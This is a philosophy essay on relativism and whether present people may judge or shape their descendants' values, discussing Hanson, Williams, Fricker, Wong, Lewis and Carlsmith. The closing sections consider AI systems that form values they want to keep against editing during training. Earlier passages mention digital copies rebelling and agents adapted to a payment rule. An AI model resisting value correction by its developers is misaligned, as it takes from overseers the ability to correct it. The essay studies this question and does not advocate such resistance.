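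By this standard B's victory looks like a gain, because B is the more adaptive lineage. But if "adaptive" means only "good at spreading", selection can never produce a loss, since whatever spread was good at spreading. Hanson clearly means more than this, because he is worried about whether civilisations survive. In his sense, a practice could spread for 49 generations and still be maladaptive. If B's copies rebelled in generation 60 and destroyed both lineages, few people would still call B's way of life adaptive.

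A commenter on the same post complains that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. A culture can be adaptive because it spreads, or because its members have many children. An AI can be adaptive because it earns money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. These senses can easily conflict, as in the commenter's example of modern capitalism, which makes firms rich while birth rates fall. The agents that got nine sums in ten wrong were also well adapted, but only to a payment rule the experimenters had chosen.

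Much therefore depends on who selects the agents. A reply to *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems with dogs. Dogs evolved to be friendly because people decided which of them could breed, and people still decide which AI systems to build and release. If customers decide how many agents of each lineage to run, B's growth reflects what customers want, as well as what they don't know or would rather not think about. They may be choosing B only because it is cheaper.

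In a conversation Lantz reports, Katja tells Hanson that she doesn't mind if her tastes in food change, so long as she still values eating food she likes. When Hanson asks which change would worry her, she suggests AIs that just want to make a profit, and he answers that people already want to make a profit. But people usually want other things as well, and in a competitive market an agent that wanted only profit might well be the best adapted.

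Facts about what survives do not show that survival matters most. Someone has to care about survival, and Hanson evidently does. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that his culture's songs, stories and monuments bring tears to his eyes, but that he "can't stay loyal" to it now that he sees it as broken. He is judging his culture by a standard that overrides his attachments, and an appraiser relativist can take that to be his considered view.

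Even agents who don't value adaptiveness for its own sake have some reason to care about it, because a value can't protect anyone once nobody holds it. If A's agents keep their rule and die out, they will save no more copies. They might decide to make their rule easier to follow, for example by pausing copies more often and waking them when computers are available. But they would be valuing growth as a means of protecting copies, and would give up only so much protection for it. They could also prefer a short history in which nobody ended a copy against its will to a long one in which B prospered, and a relativist could not point to any mistake in that preference.

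## May present people criticise or shape their descendants' values?

Suppose present people expect their descendants to end conscious copies without consent. They could say that this would be wrong. They could also try to prevent it, for instance by building computers that shut down when anyone ends a copy, or try to influence their descendants' values so that nobody wants to end copies. Someone can accept one of these responses and reject another. For example, many parents tell their adult children that their politics are mistaken but would never try to stop them from voting.

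An appraiser relativist can judge descendants by present standards, no matter how remote those descendants are. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such judgments lose their point at a great enough distance.

### Williams's relativism of distance

Williams did not think ethics was objective, but he also denied that "wrong" means "wrong for a given society". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he argues that members of a traditional society who have never thought about any other way of life cannot discover, on first meeting outsiders, that their word for "wrong" had applied only to themselves all along. They will react with the ideas they already have. If the outsiders practise human sacrifice, the society's members will see the deliberate killing of a captive, and their horror need not rest on any misunderstanding.

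But Williams also thought that once people understand how much ethical outlooks vary, and why, it is inadequate to keep saying that they are right and everyone else is wrong. His compromise, first set out in the 1970s in *The Truth in Relativism*, depends on the idea of a real option. An outlook is a real option for a group if they already have it or could live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Two outlooks are in real confrontation when both are real options for some group. The confrontation is notional when people know about both outlooks but at least one is not a real option. According to his relativism of distance, words such as "right" and "wrong" apply to an outlook only in a real confrontation.

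Williams thinks there is no point in grading the outlook of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because nobody today could live as they did. An ethical outlook can stop being a real option without anyone having refuted it. Williams treats science differently. Phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of combustion, is not a real option for chemists either, but they still call it false because it conflicts with much that they know.

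Ordinary people may share some of this attitude. *Relativism of Distance* (Gaitán and Viciana, 2018) cites experiments in which relativist answers are common when the people concerned are far away in space or time. But this is only evidence about what people think, and distance might just make them care less.

### When values change step by step

Williams applies his view to the future as well as the past, but it fits the future less well. Suppose generation 0 holds that nobody may end a conscious copy without its consent. Generation 1 lets people pause copies, and generation 2 lets them leave copies paused forever. By generation 8, people routinely end copies without consent to save electricity. Each generation could adopt the next one's outlook without deceiving itself, but generation 0 could not live by generation 8's outlook, just as a samurai could not live by ours.

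On Williams's view, generation 0 can criticise generation 1 but not generation 8. However, the best reason for objecting to the first step may be that it leads to the last, and generation 0 loses that reason if it cannot criticise the last step. Williams holds that distance is a matter of degree, so criticism need not stop abruptly between, say, generations 5 and 6. But if criticism weakens gradually, it is weakest where values have changed most.

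A further complication is that generation 4 might be able either to return to the old outlook or to adopt the one that generation 8 will hold. For generation 4 the confrontation is real, and its members can call the later outlook wrong. Generation 0 would have the same objection but could not properly make it. Williams might reply that generation 4 has to decide how to live, whereas the question has no practical bearing for generation 0.

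Judging our descendants' values is not entirely idle, because present people help to cause what comes later. In a paper published after his death, Williams explained that the relativism of distance applies to the past because the past is not within our "causal reach". We do not have to decide what to do about the samurai, but we may have to decide what to do about our descendants, for instance when we write laws about copies that they will inherit. We can neither live by the samurai's outlook nor do anything about it. We may also be unable to live as our remote descendants will, yet still be able to affect how they live. If judgments have a point when there is something to decide, present people can have good reason to judge an outlook they could never adopt.

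Present people may still know too little about their descendants to judge them well. Williams complains that many ethical stories about past societies are fantasies that have little to do with how anyone lived. Stories about the year 2400 are even more likely to be fantasies, since there are no records to check them against. A cautious critic will therefore say only that if descendants end conscious copies against the copies' will, they will be doing something terrible.

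### Fricker's objections and Gray's defence

Fricker (2010) argues in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* that Williams's test misplaces the line between outlooks we can criticise and outlooks we can't. Few people today could sincerely deny women the vote and feel ashamed of showing their ankles, so the Victorian outlook is not a real option for us. The test would therefore put the Victorians beyond criticism, which Williams did not intend. He also held that all confrontations between cultures in the modern world are real, but Fricker doubts that a group of Western liberals could live by the outlook of a Yemeni village.

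Fricker also asks why the possibility of conversion should matter. Someone who understands a past society well can ask whether it treated people badly without considering adopting its way of life. Williams allows that we might call past societies unjust, partly because our conceptions of justice descend from theirs. Fricker replies that many other moral concepts have a similar history. The same reasoning would let us call a future society unjust if its idea of justice had grown out of ours.

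*Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* (Gray 2024) defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by "outlooks". On Gray's account, Williams can allow people to assess other contemporary societies and those of the recent past, and recommends quietism, or making no moral assessment, where assessment is out of place. Quietism is not approval, so a quietist would not say that generation 8 is right to end copies. But even if Gray is right about when Williams thought assessment was out of place, quietism has a greater downside when applied to the future, because silence about where a new law on copies is heading may help it to pass, whereas the samurai are unaffected by what people now say about them.

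Fricker suspects that blame is what becomes inappropriate over historical distance. Her example is a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago, when nearly everyone considered this good discipline. He took no pleasure in it and was not deceiving himself. She says that what he did was bad, but that we should not blame him, because his place in history kept him from seeing what was wrong with it. In her view, we should blame people only by the standards of moral thinking that were routine in their own time, unless they personally saw further. She does blame Henry VIII for executing Anne Boleyn, because many Tudors knew that a man should not kill his wife for disappointing him.

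If nobody in generation 8 has heard a serious objection to ending copies, present people can say that the practice is bad without blaming those who follow it. This captures some of what makes agent relativism attractive, since it seems unfair to hold people to rules they had no way of recognising, but their ignorance does not make the practice right. Generation 8 might have our objections in an archive, but if they survive only there, they are hardly routine thoughts. Generation 2 differs because it grew up hearing the older view. For people like this, Fricker proposes moral-epistemic disappointment, a milder response than blame. She mainly has in mind people who are slow to accept a moral advance, but she also allows disappointment with those who are too quick to accept a change for the worse.

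### Does relativism require tolerance?

To tolerate a practice is to leave it alone while rejecting the moral judgment behind it. A familiar argument derives something like tolerance from relativism. On this argument, "right" means "right for a given society", so it is wrong to judge another society's values. Fricker recalls Williams's objection that this argument refutes itself, because the "wrong" in its conclusion is not relative to any society.

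Neither appraiser relativism nor agent relativism is any better as a basis for tolerance. Suppose present people's standard requires them to protect copies, by force if necessary. Appraiser relativism then implies that they speak truly when they say they ought to build the computers that shut down when anyone ends a copy. Agent relativism also implies that they ought to build them, because building them is an act of present people. On that view, present people do nothing wrong by stopping their descendants from ending copies, even though the descendants do nothing wrong by trying. If the present standard instead required people to let their descendants live as they chose, both views would imply that building the computers was wrong.

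The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that objectivism does not require intolerance. An objectivist may think both that a practice is absolutely wrong and that people have a right to make their own mistakes. No conclusion about interference follows from any of these theories without a further moral principle.

### Interference that one could justify

In *Moral Relativity* (1984), Wong proposed a justification principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, it is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. The principle rules out more interference if relativism is true. Suppose that our morality includes a right to free speech, while another society restricts its press for the good of the community. Our case for a free press rests on values that have authority for us but not for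 them, so facts and logic might not persuade them. Under the principle, then, we should not impose a free press on them.

Wong derived the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, so a relativist needs some other reason to accept it. The principle also gives people no reason to be tolerant if their morality does not include it.

The principle requires only that people would accept a justification, so present people could try to apply it to descendants who do not exist yet. Rational, well-informed descendants would probably not accept computers that stop them from ending copies, since the descendants in the example have made no mistake, so the principle forbids building the computers. But if present people arranged for their descendants to grow up believing that copies are sacred, those descendants would accept the arrangement. The principle would then permit present people to decide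 in advance what their descendants will want, even though it forbids blocking what they want to do.

One could require any arrangement for shaping descendants' values to have a justification that would satisfy the descendants who would otherwise have existed. But if the arrangement succeeds, those people never exist, and it is unclear how anyone could interfere with them. This requirement is easier to apply to machines that restrict people than to the upbringing that forms them.

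The principle's effect also depends on who must accept the justification. If present people must justify their interference to those who end copies, the principle gives those who end copies a veto over protecting them. Wong could make an exception for people who are interfering with others, just as a police officer need not persuade a mugger. But many serious moral disagreements are about how some people treat others, so a broad exception would permit much of the interference that the principle seemed to rule out.

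### Accommodation between generations

Wong's later books defend tolerance by appealing to accommodation, one of the constraints he thinks every adequate morality must meet. As a guide to conduct, accommodation requires people to go beyond leaving their opponents alone: they should keep relations peaceful and free of coercion, learn from their opponents, and look for compromises. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this argument draws on the universal part of Wong's theory, so it is not strictly an argument from relativism.

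Present people cannot learn from the people of 2400 or reach a compromise with them, but generations that overlap can do both. A woman of seventy and her grandson might argue about copies for years and settle on a rule both can accept, and he might later do the same with his own grandchildren. As with other gradual changes, the last compromise could be one the woman would have refused.

For remote descendants, the closest equivalent is probably to avoid arrangements that those descendants cannot change. For example, present people could write a charter that protects copies but lets a two-thirds majority amend it. This would leave their descendants room to disagree, whereas building a shutdown into every processor would not. But the charter would protect copies only while enough people wanted it to.

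### What Williams would pass on

Williams calls people in a future society "the unique case" in which we can face a purely notional alternative to our values and yet have some responsibility for it. He thinks that anyone who tried to ensure that future generations shared their values would have to be confident of those values and convinced they were objective. He regards the confidence as good but the conviction as misguided, so he concludes that "we should not try to seal determinate values into future society".

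He would still pass on knowledge, the practice of free inquiry, and resources for an adequate life. He admits that this is not neutral, because a society built around free inquiry makes some ways of life impossible. Parents also have reason to give their children more than this, since wanting to hand on one's values is part of having them.

An appraiser relativist may doubt that influencing the distant future requires a belief in objective values. People plant oaks for strangers without believing that objective values require it, and they might likewise want those strangers to be kind. Williams's restraint follows more easily if remote outlooks are beyond our judgment, but Fricker disputes that they are.

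Williams also assumes that what parents teach will not determine very much about remote generations. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of its parents' values and never recovers the rest. About 35% of the original values survive ten generations, and almost none survive a hundred. But digital agents that reproduce by copying might keep 99.9% each generation. Then about 99% would survive ten generations and about 90% a hundred, so parents who meant only to bring up their own children would have sealed their values into the future. Williams considered that new developments might give people more influence over remote generations. He advised against using it, except to pass on free inquiry and reflection.

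### C. S. Lewis and the conditioners

The writer C. S. Lewis feared that some people would use the power to shape their descendants' values. In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in an essay on who should guide the future's values, Lewis argues that every new power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. He argues that one generation will eventually be able to make its descendants whatever it pleases, and that a few hundred "conditioners" in that generation will decide what billions of later people value. Those people may have wonderful machines, but the conditioners will have decided in advance how they use them.

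Teachers have always tried to influence the young, but C. S. Lewis argues that the conditioners would differ from them in two ways. They would have far more power, and they would not believe in objective morality, which he calls the Tao. Traditional teachers believed that the Tao bound them as well as their pupils. Lewis compares these teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country is a teacher if he believes it himself, but a propagandist if he only finds it useful for his son to believe it.

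Relativists do not believe in the Tao, C. S. Lewis's term for objective morality, so his argument looks like an objection to any attempt they make to shape their descendants' values. Carlsmith points out that it would also apply to ordinary parents. A relativist who teaches her daughter to share has no objective standard to appeal to, so by Lewis's reasoning she is treating her daughter as a poultry keeper treats young birds. Even if the absence of objective morality would be as bad as Lewis says, that would not show that objective morality exists.

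A relativist can also accept part of the contrast between birds and poultry. The mother may live by the rule she teaches, explain her reasons for it, and let her daughter argue back, whereas the propagandist father does not believe what he says. A relativist can recognise this difference without asking whether either parent can appeal to an objective morality.

### Carlsmith's boulder

Carlsmith's main reply is that C. S. Lewis conflates choosing who will exist with changing someone who already exists. Carlsmith returns to the example of a boulder that you can divert so that one person is created instead of another. In this version, you create Bob, who loves joy and beauty, instead of Alice, who wants only paperclips. This brainwashes nobody, and Bob is glad to exist.

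C. S. Lewis might answer that Bob is still your slave, because you decided what he would want. Carlsmith imagines giving Bob a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips. You created Bob because you knew he would choose joy. But he can think for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because your values suited its plans, you would be as free to leave your job as you were before. This reply assumes that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. Someone who rejects that assumption should say that Bob would be no freer if chance had given him his values.

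Choosing who will exist can still be tyrannical. Carlsmith's example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None of them would complain, and the dictator would not have edited anyone's mind. This seems wrong because one man has decided everything for everyone else, including people already alive who wanted a different future. Carlsmith therefore asks for a fair and inclusive process, and for much more wisdom, before anybody makes irreversible choices about the future.

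If present people refuse to influence their descendants' values, accident, natural selection and less scrupulous people will shape those values instead. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that these influences must be better. Avoiding influence is even harder for anyone who builds a digital agent, because the agent will act on some values whether or not its builder thought about them.

### Creating, educating and editing a mind

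Editing an existing person's values differs from creating a new person with particular values, because the existing person can object. If Alice exists and wants to keep loving paperclips, rewriting her brain to make her love joy overrides her will. Carlsmith thinks this would be wrong even if joy were objectively better, much as a Christian can believe in salvation and still oppose the Inquisition.

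Education lies between the two. A parent might wish to teach only values that the child would endorse anyway, but a small child may not have settled values. Carlsmith describes a child as partly an agent and partly clay, and thinks that adults remain partly clay too, since friends, books and arguments keep changing them. He admits that this idea is easy to abuse. For example, beings who loved paperclips might decide that our values were childish and offer to educate us.

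When someone does have values of their own, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent to an influence, understand it and can walk away. He also cares about the method, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his brain directly. A relativist can say that argument is better because someone who hears an argument can answer it, though not because it leads to objective moral truth.

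Carlsmith sometimes allows changing a person's values without their consent. Suppose a Nazi is about to shoot five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, since you would also be allowed to kill him to save them. But you may not fire it at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks paperclips in her garden, however pointless you find her life. The threat to the children, not the difference between the Nazi's values and yours, justifies the dart.

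Carlsmith applies the same distinction to AI systems whose interests matter morally. While developers are still training such a system, it may, like Alice, develop values it wants to keep. If the system threatens people and they have no other safe and peaceful way to stop it, editing its values may resemble firing the dart at the Nazi. If the system is peaceful and people only want a more perfect servant, editing its values is closer to firing the dart at the neighbour.

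The distinction between creating minds and editing them is difficult to defend on its own. Carlsmith concedes that it depends on treating existing people very differently from merely possible ones, which is hard to do consistently. A company forbidden to edit Alice could delete her and create Bob, which would alter nobody's values but would not protect Alice. So a rule against editing minds protects them only if there is also a rule against ending them, and the descendants who end copies have abandoned that second rule.
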